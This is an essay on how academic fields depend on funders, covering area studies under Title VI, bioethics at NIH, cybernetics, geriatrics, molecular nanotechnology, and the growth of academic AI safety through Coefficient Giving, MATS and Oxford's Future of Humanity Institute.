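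Area studies thus ended up in much the same position as law and economics, with its scholars in posts that other departments controlled. History departments still wanted historians of China. Economics departments had employed many regional specialists when development was a fashionable subject, but they largely lost interest in them after turning to formal models.

The professors were also free to disagree with the people paying for their centres. Many specialists on Southeast Asia opposed the Vietnam War, and Latin Americanists criticised American policy towards Cuba. Others preferred to study literature, and one Ford official, Reuben Frodin, would exclaim "not another study of Pushkin?!", though he fought to keep the funding going. Most academics would count this independence as a success, but it gave the field enemies in Washington. Years before the 2025 cuts, The Daily Signal's *Taxpayers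 Shouldn’t Have to Support Leftist Foreign Policy Centers at Universities* set out the case for ending Title VI made by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

### Two years of cancelled money

In spring 2025 the U.S. Department of Education disbanded the office that ran Title VI. In September it sent all 228 grantees the same notice ending their current grants. Its stated reason was that the programmes did not advance "American interests or values". Magdó (2026), in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES*, reports that 80 centres and programmes appealed, and that the department rejected every appeal with identical letters. Magdó is well informed but not neutral, because she helps run a centre at the University of Pittsburgh and is on the board of the centres' national council.

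Congress had provided $75.4 million for Title VI in 2025, according to NAFSA, an association of international educators. It had not voted to end the programme, but its stopgap budget did not specify how the department should spend the money. The department moved the whole international education account, about $86 million, to a one-time payment to historically Black colleges, according to *Funding for International Education Terminated* by NAICU, the association of private colleges.

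In January 2026 Congress tried again. The president had requested no money for Title VI, but both parties supported $70.4 million and a requirement that the department keep enough staff to run it. In June the department replaced the usual competition with a new one, for centres "aligned with areas of national need", and gave universities 25 days to apply. It expected to make about 50 awards, which NAICU's *Washington Update* put at $1.2 million to $1.4 million each over four years. The department apparently planned to pay for all four years from one year's budget, which would have protected the winners from another cancellation halfway through.

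On 25 September 2026, the White House moved to cancel nearly $70 million of the money through a method known as a pocket rescission, which *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs* (Knott, 2026) explains. The president may withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them. If he sends the request a few days before the financial year ends, the money expires before Congress can act. The White House said the programmes had strayed from their purpose and supported "wasteful and divisive projects". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the method illegal and repeated that view four days later, according to *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* (Spitalniak, 2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, also called it a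 clear violation of the law.

Area studies had kept the support of Congress, which a foundation planning a handover would normally try to secure. It lost its government funding because the administration was unwilling to spend the money.

### Who was exposed

The grants were small by university standards. Thirteen centres for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia lost a little over $3.3 million in centre grants between them, or about $250,000 each, which is the illustrative cost of one professor for a year. Fellowships added to the loss, and Ohio State's CSEEES's *Update on U.S. Department of Education Funds* (2025) put that centre's total gap at nearly $500,000 a year. Magdó's account shows who depended on the money:

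| Who or what | After the 2025 cancellation |
|---|---|
| Students on language fellowships | About 1,900 awards lost, worth over $30 million; some centres covered part of the cost |
| Outreach and fellowship coordinators | Some received layoff notices for spring 2026, and others changed jobs |
| Language teachers outside the tenure system | Hiring freezes and some lost posts |
| Centres | Some had no operating budget for 2025–26 |
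| Tenured professors | No reported job losses, but centre directors were unsure of their teaching relief |

Tenured professors may still feel the effects later. A historian of Central Asia needs students who can read the region's languages. *Trump administration cuts diminish foreign language education at MSU* (The State News, 2025) reports that fewer people were studying foreign languages at Michigan State University by November 2025. When that historian retires, the department will have fewer qualified candidates and a weaker case for replacing her. The University of Texas at Austin has already merged several language departments, including Slavic and Eurasian studies.

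The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced that it would close all six of its area studies centres after the cancellation of Title VI funding. The centres had won about $12 million in Title VI money for the four years from 2022, according to the university's *Carolina area studies centers awarded $12 million in federal education grants*. Leaders blamed the lost grants, but the university was also trying to cut more than $85 million from its budget. The director of the institute for Latin America told The Assembly that federal money was only about 10% of her institute's funding. Losing a tenth of its budget would not normally close an institute, so the cancellation may have mattered as much for the excuse it gave administrators as for the lost money.

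Former students, schools and foreign partners sent in more than 400 pages of letters, and the university said it would revise the decision. Under the revised decision, all six centres still ceased to exist as distinct units on 30 June 2026, and a single new unit with fewer staff took over their main activities. Asia Carolinas' *UNC Chapel Hill’s Carolina Asia Center to Close* lists what would continue from the Asia centre: its visiting scholars' programme, a Southeast Asia project with a Henry Luce Foundation grant until summer 2027, and other programmes with secure funding. The centres' affiliated professors had always held their posts in departments. The Latin American institute looked after three endowed professorships, which don't depend on a federal budget.

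### Ethics research and the National Institutes of Health

Bioethics came to rely on federal research money partly through genetics. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, it set aside part of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, such as who should be allowed to see a person's test results. This gave bioethicists a regular source of grants within NIH. Medical schools presumably also found it easier to employ bioethicists whose grants covered part of their salaries.

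Elizabeth Ginexi, who managed NIH grants for 22 years, told a congressional task force that NIH had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants across all fields between January 2025 and April 2026 (*Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D*, 2026). Courts had ordered NIH to restore some of them, but more than $450 million was still lost. Ginexi did not say how many of the grants were in bioethics. The cuts fell disproportionately on infectious disease, vaccines and health disparities, and work on health disparities overlaps with bioethicists' work on fairness in medicine.

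The NSF has paid for different work from the NIH, including studies of science and society and of how to teach researchers to behave ethically. A group led by Sandra Soo-Jin Lee at Columbia University is tracing what has happened to both agencies' support. It has mapped the NIH's grants in some detail, according to Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Project Outline*, but the extent of the NSF's pauses and cancellations is less well understood. The damage has been uneven. The Hastings Center, for example, spent more federal money in 2025 than in 2022.

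In April 2026 NIH invited researchers to propose projects on bioethics, including informed consent and artificial intelligence. The invitation, *Strengthening Biomedical Research, Promoting Trust, and Improving Health through Bioethics Research* (2026), is a "highlighted topic", which describes an area of interest to the agency but offers no separate funding. Bioethicists can still win grants, but they have to compete through the general application routes. Of the thirteen participating institutes, only those for cancer and for neurological disorders wrote that they might dedicate funds. The genome institute listed ethical, legal and social research among its interests but made no such statement.

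The Greenwall Foundation responded to the federal changes in 2025 with a Gap Funding Initiative for its current and former faculty scholars whose research had suffered. Supporting 70 of them for a year at an illustrative $250,000 each would cost about $17.5 million, three times Greenwall's total spending in 2024. The foundation can therefore help some scholars through a bad year but cannot replace NIH funding.

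As in area studies, the people most at risk are those paid from the grants, such as research coordinators and recent graduates on temporary contracts. A tenured philosopher who loses a grant keeps her post, and medical schools still have to teach ethics. Tenure gives professors in medical schools less protection, because it may not guarantee their full salary.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that could soon make the risk permanent. According to Ginexi, who urged Congress to block it, the rule would let political appointees end a grant at any time without cause. A dean could then no longer count on even a five-year federal grant to pay five years of salary.

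### Lasting support or a new dependence

The historical record supports defenders of federal funding. Title VI paid for centres for 67 years before the 2025 cancellation, more than twice as long as the Whitaker Foundation existed. Before the recent closures, the Rockefeller Archive Center wrote that most of the programmes and centres started with foundation money were still intact.

They also argue that nobody else will pay. Few students want to learn Azeri in any given year, so a university that hires according to enrolment won't teach it, but the government may suddenly need people who speak it. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, told Blake for *How Trump’s Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (2026) that the programmes were "necessary" and more than "nice to have". She and others pointed to the demand for Urdu and Farsi after the attacks of September 2001, and she also cited the war in Ukraine.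 Ginexi makes a similar case for NIH, which funds research on rare diseases because there is no market for it. The American Historical Association's *Senate FY2026 International Education Funding* (2025) cites a letter supporting the language programmes from 22 senators, led by a Democrat and a Republican.

These are good reasons for the government to pay, but they don't make its payments reliable. *Area Studies in the Age of Globalization* observes that once Title VI became central to the field's funding, academic struggles over money focused on federal allocations. Title VI also worked rather like a permanent matching grant. Universities hired language teachers and supported centres partly to stay competitive for the next award, and Magdó writes that the cancellation removed this incentive overnight. Whitaker's matching grants also ended, but universities had known the end date for years.

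Ford could in principle have avoided the problem by endowing the centres. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since the early 1960s, so its $120 million would be worth about $1.2 billion today. If universities had invested the money and its value had kept pace with inflation, a 4.5% payout would now yield about $54 million a year, close to the $60 million or so that centres and fellowships lost in 2025. But in the early 1960s the same endowment would have produced only about $5.4 million a year for fifteen universities to share, when they had hardly anyone qualified to teach the subject.

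## Fields that lost their base or never gained one

Professors of area studies still had posts in history and language departments when the government cancelled their grants. Cybernetics had far fewer such posts. Academic geriatrics has professors but can't fill its training places, and the proponents of molecular nanotechnology never won over the scientists who might have hired them. Cybernetics, geriatrics and molecular nanotechnology all had money and able supporters at some point, so their difficulties may show which institutional weaknesses are dangerous. But weak science or low pay could also explain these difficulties.

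### Famous members and few posts

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to adjust what it does next, as a thermostat does. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation paid for a series of conferences on cybernetics. Attendees included the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the engineer Claude Shannon and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. The movement had eminent members and a regular meeting place, which on Frickel and Gross's theory gave it good prospects. But its members already had careers in other subjects, and the conferences gave universities no reason to create posts in cybernetics.

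Heinz von Foerster brought the subject to the University of Illinois, where he was a professor of electrical engineering. He was an expert on vacuum tubes at a time when engineers were turning to semiconductors. After the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch invited him to the Macy conferences, which the foundation paid for, he became editor of their proceedings. According to Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, by 1958 his tube laboratory was gone and he had secured Air Force money for a new Biological Computer Laboratory.

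The laboratory was an independent division within the department of electrical engineering, according to *A Brief History of the BCL*. The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who wrote one of the subject's main textbooks, was a professor there until 1972. The laboratory relied on temporary funding. *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"* counts 25 grants by the time it closed in 1975, or about three every two years.

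The closure has at least three possible reasons. One is the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military funding to research with a direct military use. *WUC, Page 15*, a timeline of events on the Illinois campus, dates the amendment's effect to 1969 or 1970. Von Foerster's work on self-organising systems would have been hard to justify under it. However, the laboratory stayed open for about five years after that.

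Another possible reason is that von Foerster left. ECE ILLINOIS's *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory* reports that he retired and moved to California in 1975, and that the laboratory closed after he left. But he was only 63, and Open Humanities Press' *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) describes the retirement as unwanted. If he retired because the money had run out, his departure was more a result of the laboratory's troubles than a cause.

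The third is the work itself. Cyberneticists had come to argue that science has to include the observer in its account of the world, because every statement comes from an observer. ECE ILLINOIS reports that scientists strongly resisted this idea in the 1970s, just when the laboratory would have needed civilian reviewers' support to replace its military funding.

The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most. Engineers and computer scientists took up the mathematics of feedback and information and still use it, which counts against the view that cybernetics failed because its science was weak. But they could use it without calling themselves cyberneticists or asking for a department. Illinois kept its electrical engineering department, which had no obligation to replace von Foerster with another cyberneticist. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies also closed after its founders left,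 but by then psychology departments were hiring the people it had trained.

Much of what remains of cybernetics at Illinois is in the archives. *ECE ILLINOIS and Illinois Archives to open window on cybernetic past* (Hutchinson, 2017) reported that a federal humanities grant would pay to digitise the papers of von Foerster, Ashby, Wiener and McCulloch.

### Half a billion dollars for geriatrics

Geriatrics is the medical care of old people, who often have several illnesses and take many drugs. The John A. Hartford Foundation made its first grants in the field in 1983, and by the end of the 1990s it funded almost nothing else. Isaacs/Jellinek's *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact* (2019), which the foundation commissioned, counts 577 grants worth $473.7 million up to April 2015. About 71% of the money went to training, including $171.8 million for doctors, $87.0 million for nurses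 and $64.4 million for social workers.

The Hartford Foundation began by paying to retrain mid-career medical professors in geriatrics. By 1986 it had funded 29 and realised that this was too slow. The country had at most 200 academic geriatricians, and by one projection it would need 2,000 by 1990. In 1988 the foundation started paying for Centers of Excellence at ten medical schools, and the number of centres eventually reached 28. They supported fellows and junior faculty who would go on to train other geriatricians.

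The centres cost $71.5 million, including management, and supported 1,164 people, at about $61,000 each. That would fund a post for three months at the illustrative $250,000 a year used earlier. Medical schools and other funders must have paid for most of these people's careers, so Hartford got a great deal of academic work for its money.

Other funders have also supported the research. In a survey answered by 29% of the people the centres had supported, respondents reported winning more than $1.1 billion in research grants. The total for everyone supported is probably higher, though many would have won grants without Hartford. Hartford and two other foundations launched the Beeson awards for early-career researchers in 1994, and the National Institute on Aging, a federal agency, now shares the cost. In an evaluation, Beeson scholars were more likely than similar holders of federal awards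 to study common problems of old age, such as falls, and to stay at the institution where they had trained.

The number of practising geriatricians has followed a very different course:

| Year | Geriatricians in the United States | Hartford's medical centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | about 715 doctors who listed geriatrics as an emphasis | none |
| 1992 | 6,789 certified | 10 |
| 1996 | 11,184 certified | 10 |
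| 2010 | 8,734 certified | about 27 |
| About 2018 | fewer than 7,300 certified | support ended |

Hartford probably deserves little credit for the early rise. Doctors could not get certified in geriatrics until 1988, and many of those certified by 1992 had presumably been treating old people for years. Isaacs/Jellinek gives Hartford more credit, calculating that the centres' fellows and faculty could have taught 22,000 trainees by then. But hearing some lectures on geriatrics does not make a student a geriatrician, and the centres supported only about 48 people a year.

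The decline is better evidence. It began after 1996 and continued while Hartford was opening more centres, so the foundation's later withdrawal cannot have started it. A shortage of training places doesn't explain it either, because many places are empty. Doctors specialise in geriatrics by taking a fellowship after residency. They filled 52% of 400 places in 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Geriatric residency slots go unfilled, report finds*. For fellowships starting in 2026, they filled only 151 of 388 places (38.9%), according to Trilliant Health's *Most Internal Medicine Residents Continue to Specialize* (2026). That was the lowest rate among the twelve fields it compared.

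By contrast, doctors filled all 1,347 places in cardiology that year, and 84% of fellowships in all subjects, according to NRMP (2026), the organisation that matches doctors to training posts. NRMP's *Fellowship Fill Rate and Applicant Participation Rise* (2026) reported better overall results for the next round, in December 2026. The fill rate for infectious diseases, which also struggles to recruit, rose from 60.9% to 66.7%, according to Pfeiffer's *ID fellowship fill rates rise in 2026 Match* (2026). Geriatrics may also have recovered a little, but its fill rate had much further to rise.

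### Whether low pay is the reason

The traditional form of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays doctors for each service and influences what many private insurers pay. A geriatrician may need an hour to work out which of a patient's twelve drugs is making her dizzy, and will earn much less for it than a cardiologist earns for a procedure. Christopher Langston, who directed Hartford's programmes, thought many doctors could not use what the foundation had taught them because it did not fit into an 11-minute visit.

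Geriatricians earn about $292,000 a year on average, less than half of what cardiologists earn. A young doctor with large student debts also has to give up a year of full pay to train in geriatrics. Norman Volk, a former chair of Hartford's board, made a similar point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), and estimated that the country needed about 20,000 geriatric specialists but had fewer than 7,000.

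A comparison of specialties supports the idea that pay affects recruitment. Trilliant Health found that the three specialties with the highest fill rates were among the best paid in medicine, while geriatrics, infectious diseases and nephrology had the lowest fill rates and were among the worst paid. But pay isn't the whole reason. Endocrinology isn't well paid either, yet it filled 97.7% of its places. Fill rates for geriatrics also ranged from 16.7% in Virginia to 76.5% in Massachusetts, although Medicare is national. Some of that variation is probably chance, since a state may offer only a few places, but the range suggests that a strong programme can attract doctors despite the pay.

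Axios' *New doctors just aren't that interested in geriatrics* (2023) reports that the National Resident Matching Program blamed the low interest on poor pay and little exposure to geriatrics during training. Isaacs and Jellinek add long hours and low prestige. The Hartford Foundation could address exposure and prestige, and several people told the reviewers that it had made ageing a respectable subject, but its fellowships could not change what Medicare paid for an appointment.

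The foundation might have tried harder to change the payment rules. It spent about 14 times as much on training as on public policy. Volk recalled that board members' meetings with senators were cordial but fruitless, and the board concluded that it could have little influence. One of its grantees later showed that at least small changes were possible. Jürgen Unützer, a psychiatrist, had developed a way for family doctors to treat depressed older patients with advice from a specialist. A trial found it more than twice as effective as the usual treatment, but doctors could not easily get paid for it. In 2016 he worked with Medicare officials on new billing codes that let doctors charge for the extra work.

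Low payments probably affect university posts too. Medical professors often earn part of their salaries by treating patients, and a geriatrician is likely to bring in less than a cardiologist. A medical school may therefore prefer to give a vacant post to a cardiologist, even if it admires the geriatrician's research.

### What Hartford left behind

In 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation announced that it would move from training academics to changing how doctors, nurses and social workers care for patients. Langston wrote in the foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging* that the main training programmes had funding for another three to five years, and that the foundation was looking for ways to sustain many of them afterwards. The foundation made no new grants to its longstanding training programmes in 2013 or 2014. Duke University's *John A. Hartford Foundation's Centers of Excellence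 (CoE)* shows a grant for Duke's centre ending in December 2016.

The centres had already discovered the risk of relying on one foundation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Hartford's endowment fell by a third in a year, and its new grants dropped from $47.7 million in 2007 to $14 million in 2009. Hartford kept renewing its main programmes through the slump, though it had much less money to give. A medical school whose own budget had also shrunk would have struggled to replace the grants.

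The most durable results are probably those that professional bodies wrote into their requirements. The American Board of Surgery added geriatrics to its certification examination in 2000, and about 24,000 surgeons had qualified under the new rules by 2017. Eight related specialties later added questions on ageing to their examinations.

Nursing schools changed even more. In the mid-1990s, 23% required a course in geriatrics. Less than a decade later, 92% of bachelor's programmes included the subject in at least one course. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the change, because including a subject in a course is much easier than requiring a separate one. Still, the association of nursing colleges now expects every graduate of these programmes to know some geriatrics.

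These requirements don't depend on Hartford's money. But as with medical ethics, a school can usually meet the requirements with the staff it already has, and they give graduates little reason to specialise. One respondent told the reviewers, "There's no market for geriatric social workers."

Academic geriatrics has research money and a recognised subject to teach, but it may run short of people. The fellows Hartford supported around 1990 are now approaching retirement. Medical schools will have to replace them from groups as small as the 151 doctors who took up fellowships in 2026, most of whom may prefer to treat patients. A dean who can't find a good geriatrician may eventually give the post to another specialty, even if nobody in the school wants geriatrics to shrink.

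### Quarrelling with the chemists

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things atom by atom. Its advocates imagine tiny machines called assemblers that would bond atoms precisely enough to make "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Eric Drexler founded the field, and a small number of people have promoted it since the mid-1980s, largely with philanthropic money. It has attracted little scientific attention.

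In his case studies for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of molecular nanotechnology made their own task harder by writing for the general public before they had done much technical work. They got a good deal of press coverage, which annoyed chemists who thought their own research deserved the attention more. Some chemists also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought the field large sums of money. The advocates also wrote dismissively about established science. All this gave chemists reasons to keep them out, although the advocates needed chemists as recruits and as reviewers of their grant applications.

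The advocates' publicity did not bring them a share of the federal money for nanotechnology. President George W. Bush signed a law supporting the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2003, but the initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology. Established scientists had gained the government's support and the name, and they already had university posts and laboratories where they could use the money.

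Assemblers may be impractical. Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the field's slow growth, and he is very uncertain whether the quarrel made any difference. His other example of slow growth is cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Cryonicists also sought publicity early and disparaged the nearest scientists, the cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. But the prospect of revival is also doubtful, so either doubts about feasibility or conflict with nearby scientists could explain the slow growth of both fields.

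Fields that prospered even though their members were rude to neighbouring disciplines are a better test. Richard Posner told family lawyers that nearly everything they believed was wrong, and law schools kept hiring people who thought as he did. The early bioethicists annoyed many doctors but later wrote the textbooks for medical students. Posner's readers could check his arguments, and courts and government commissions asked bioethicists for advice. The advocates of assemblers had no working device to show, and the government could support nanotechnology without them.

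The evidence therefore points more to doubtful science than to incivility. The quarrel may still have made the science harder to settle, because the chemists best able to test whether any part of the idea could work had little reason to risk their reputations on it.

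## What academic AI safety has built so far

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that pursue aims nobody intended. It includes technical work, such as testing AI models and training them to act as people want, and research on the laws and institutions that could govern them. Researchers disagree about how much else belongs to the field. An engineer who checks that a self-driving car can detect pedestrians in fog is plainly working on safety, but many of the people who built up AI safety as a separate field were worried that very capable systems could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe.

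The second group started mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern work on alignment, which means making AI act according to human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He founded the independent Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

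Estimates of the field's size depend on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people work full time on technical AI safety. This figure adds up the staff of known organisations, so it probably misses computer science professors who spend only part of their time on the subject. More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022, but anyone can add that label to a profile.

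### One large funder and several smaller ones

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the closest thing the field has to a founding funder. It commissioned Muehlhauser's case studies of how young fields grow when it was deciding how to build up AI safety. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits Elon Musk with the first major funding for AI safety work, but Coefficient has given steadily since then, on a scale few private donors in the field can match.

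Transformer reports that Coefficient has put more than $205 million since January 2024 towards groups "navigating transformative AI", including non-profits, universities and individual researchers. That is roughly $100 million a year over about two years. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, though the article is critical of the community Coefficient supports. At its peak, Whitaker spent $60 million to $70 million a year on biomedical engineering, or about $120 million in today's money. AI safety therefore has a funder of similar size, but Whitaker gave most of its money to universities, and Transformer does not say how much of the $205 million went to them.

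The total must be higher by now. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a more recent tally, relies on Coefficient's public grants and has no total for the nonpublic ones. Ohio State's *Event Recap* gives a newer figure of more than $4 billion since 2014, but that covers everything Coefficient supports, including causes unrelated to AI. Without the nonpublic grants, outsiders can't calculate Coefficient's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Transformer says only that effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, "dominates the AI safety ecosystem".

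At a 4.5% payout, $205 million would endow about 37 professorships at an illustrative cost of $250,000 a year each. Coefficient Giving mostly makes much shorter commitments. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Academics, non-profits, companies and independent researchers could all apply. Two years is long enough to test an idea, but too short to support a doctoral student to graduation or an assistant professor to tenure. Whitaker's Leadership Awards and the Moore-Sloan data science grants both lasted five years.

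Other foundations have also funded this work. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. It has also given $500,000 to three faculty members at Ohio State University for AI safety research, and $92,364 to a fourth for work on making language models safer during use.

Government money is harder to get. Transformer finds that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. The NSF opened a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023, but did so jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million. Foundations and the AI developers Anthropic and Amazon contributed to it.

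AI safety thus passes the third test, research money from someone other than the founding funder, but less clearly than biomedical engineering does. Some of the government money is for programmes funded jointly with the founding funder, and some of the other outside money comes from companies whose products the researchers may want to criticise. Neither arrangement necessarily harms the quality of the work, but a joint programme gives little evidence of whether a government would continue alone, and the American government has not had to make that choice.

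### Professors in computer science

Universities have begun to hire people who work on AI safety, mostly in computer science departments. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard's Kempner Institute and is about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia is "not hurting for students". Academics can also move into the field after they are hired. The Ohio State researchers already had faculty posts when they won money for safety research, as Henry Manne's law professors did when they took up economics.

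The best-known centres also relied on people who were already established. Stuart Russell had taught computer science at Berkeley for decades before he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016.

| Centre or group | Founding funder | University home | Faculty posts | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (2005) | James Martin, an entrepreneur | Faculty of Philosophy | Researchers mostly had contracts of two or three years | Closed in 2024 |
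| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge (2012) | Private donors, including the programmer Jaan Tallinn | A research centre of the university | Two of its three founders already had Cambridge posts | Mainly grants and gifts |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2016) | Open Philanthropy | Electrical engineering and computer sciences | Russell's post is much older than the centre | The university pays Russell; the centre relies mainly on grants and gifts |
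| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford (2018) | Open Philanthropy and two private donors | Faculty of Philosophy | 15 full-time researchers in late 2021 | Closed in 2025 |
| Safety researchers at the University of Montreal | No single founder | Computer science | Krueger and Yoshua Bengio are professors | The university, governments and private donors |

Of these centres, Russell's fits the definition most closely. The Cambridge centre also studies pandemics and other threats, and the Global Priorities Institute studied how to do the most good, with AI as one topic among several.

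The field has some posts that meet the first test, hard money, but apparently no one has counted them. A count would need a rule for deciding whose work qualifies. If a department replaces Saphra with an expert on language models, for instance, the post might count as AI safety under one rule and as ordinary machine learning under another. The professors are secure under either rule, but the field is much less sure of keeping their posts, because a computer science department that loses a safety researcher can hire a specialist in robotics instead.

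Russell is in his sixties, so Berkeley may be among the first universities to face that choice. Its decision would be informative but hard to interpret, because Berkeley hired him as a general expert on AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook long before he founded the centre. The department could therefore choose someone with no interest in safety and still feel it had replaced him properly.

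Whether AI safety passes the second test, degrees and required courses, also depends on how the field is defined. People who study the risk of losing control of AI generally earn degrees in something else. When the Future of Humanity Institute began paying for doctoral scholarships in 2018, its students were working towards degrees in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. On a broader definition, Britain has doctoral programmes in AI safety. The national research funder has paid for one in "safe and trusted" AI at King's College London and Imperial College London since 2019, and for another at York, on the safety of autonomous systems, since 2024. A few doctoral programmes on fixed-term government grants meet the degree test only in part. Biomedical engineering, by comparison, has 118 accredited bachelor's programmes in the United States.

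### A fellowship that supplies employers

Much of the field's training takes place outside universities. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, is the largest scheme and matches early-career researchers with mentors for about twelve weeks. According to Transformer, a small circle of donors close to effective altruism funds it. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a first full-scale cohort of 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* describes one of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS says about 2,200 people applied for the 2026 cohort, so roughly one in eighteen got in.

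Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. That is probably too high. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, wrote in September 2025 that applications had been growing by 70% a year (Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*). Over three years that comes to

1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9,

or about fivefold. For a twentyfold rise, applications would have had to multiply by 2.7 every year. The two figures may count different things, such as people in one case and applications to individual mentors in the other, but Kidd is closer to the data. Fivefold growth is still very fast. Geriatrics, by comparison, filled fewer than half of its fellowships for 2026.

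Each fellow in the next cohort will receive a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. Stipends and computing for 120 fellows would cost about $5.2 million before housing, food and staff, slightly less than endowing one professorship. A funder who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years will naturally prefer to fund the fellows.

MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who took part before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". An earlier advertisement, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gave an incomplete list of where more than 200 alumni worked. It included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and three non-profits, but no universities. By mid-2026 the programme had 527 alumni, and a tenth of them had co-founded AI safety start-ups, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

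The fellows' qualifications help to explain this. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that 40% of alumni had only a bachelor's degree, another 40% had at most a master's, and 20% had a doctorate. Four in five would therefore have needed years more study before most universities would consider them for a professorship. Their most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which few tenure committees would count.

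Their work has since become more academic. MATS now counts more than 215 research publications and 17,000 citations, up from 115 papers and 5,200 citations in the earlier advertisement. Alumni also seem to value MATS partly as a credential. In a 2025 survey answered by 123 people, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumés, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Those who replied were probably the more successful alumni. But a fellowship that gets people hired by AI companies serves as a credential, as a doctorate does for future professors, and takes only a few months.

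Olin's fellowships at Miami gave economists the qualification that law schools asked for, and about half of the fellows got academic posts. MATS, by contrast, prepares people for the employers that already want them, most of which are not universities. Its donors may be happy with that, but it means that the field's most popular training programme has done little to fill university posts, and that a department looking for a safety researcher may have to outbid companies. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI.

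### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, and it lasted nineteen years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives an insider's account of its finances. Up to 2016 the institute received about £4.2 million. The Oxford Martin School, which Martin had endowed, supplied 60%, the reinsurance company Amlin supplied 20% in return for research on risk models, and private donors gave the rest. In the early years the institute could afford only three salaried researchers besides its director, and sometimes had to do less relevant work to pay the bills.

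Funding increased greatly after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than three times what the institute's main backers had given in its first decade, and was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute did not close for lack of money. Sandberg writes that much of the £13.3 million was never spent, because the faculty had little administrative capacity to hire and then froze hiring. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

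The faculty's reasons are less clear. Oxford has said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and that the institute made an "important contribution" to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle their work. Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, another magazine that Coefficient helps fund, but it also includes the case against the institute.

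Some of that case concerns small things, such as staff using Gmail instead of the university's email and travelling without risk assessments. The faculty also paid every month for a SIM card that the institute had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before helping to start the Cambridge centre, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scheme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg largely accepts the criticism, writing that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality".

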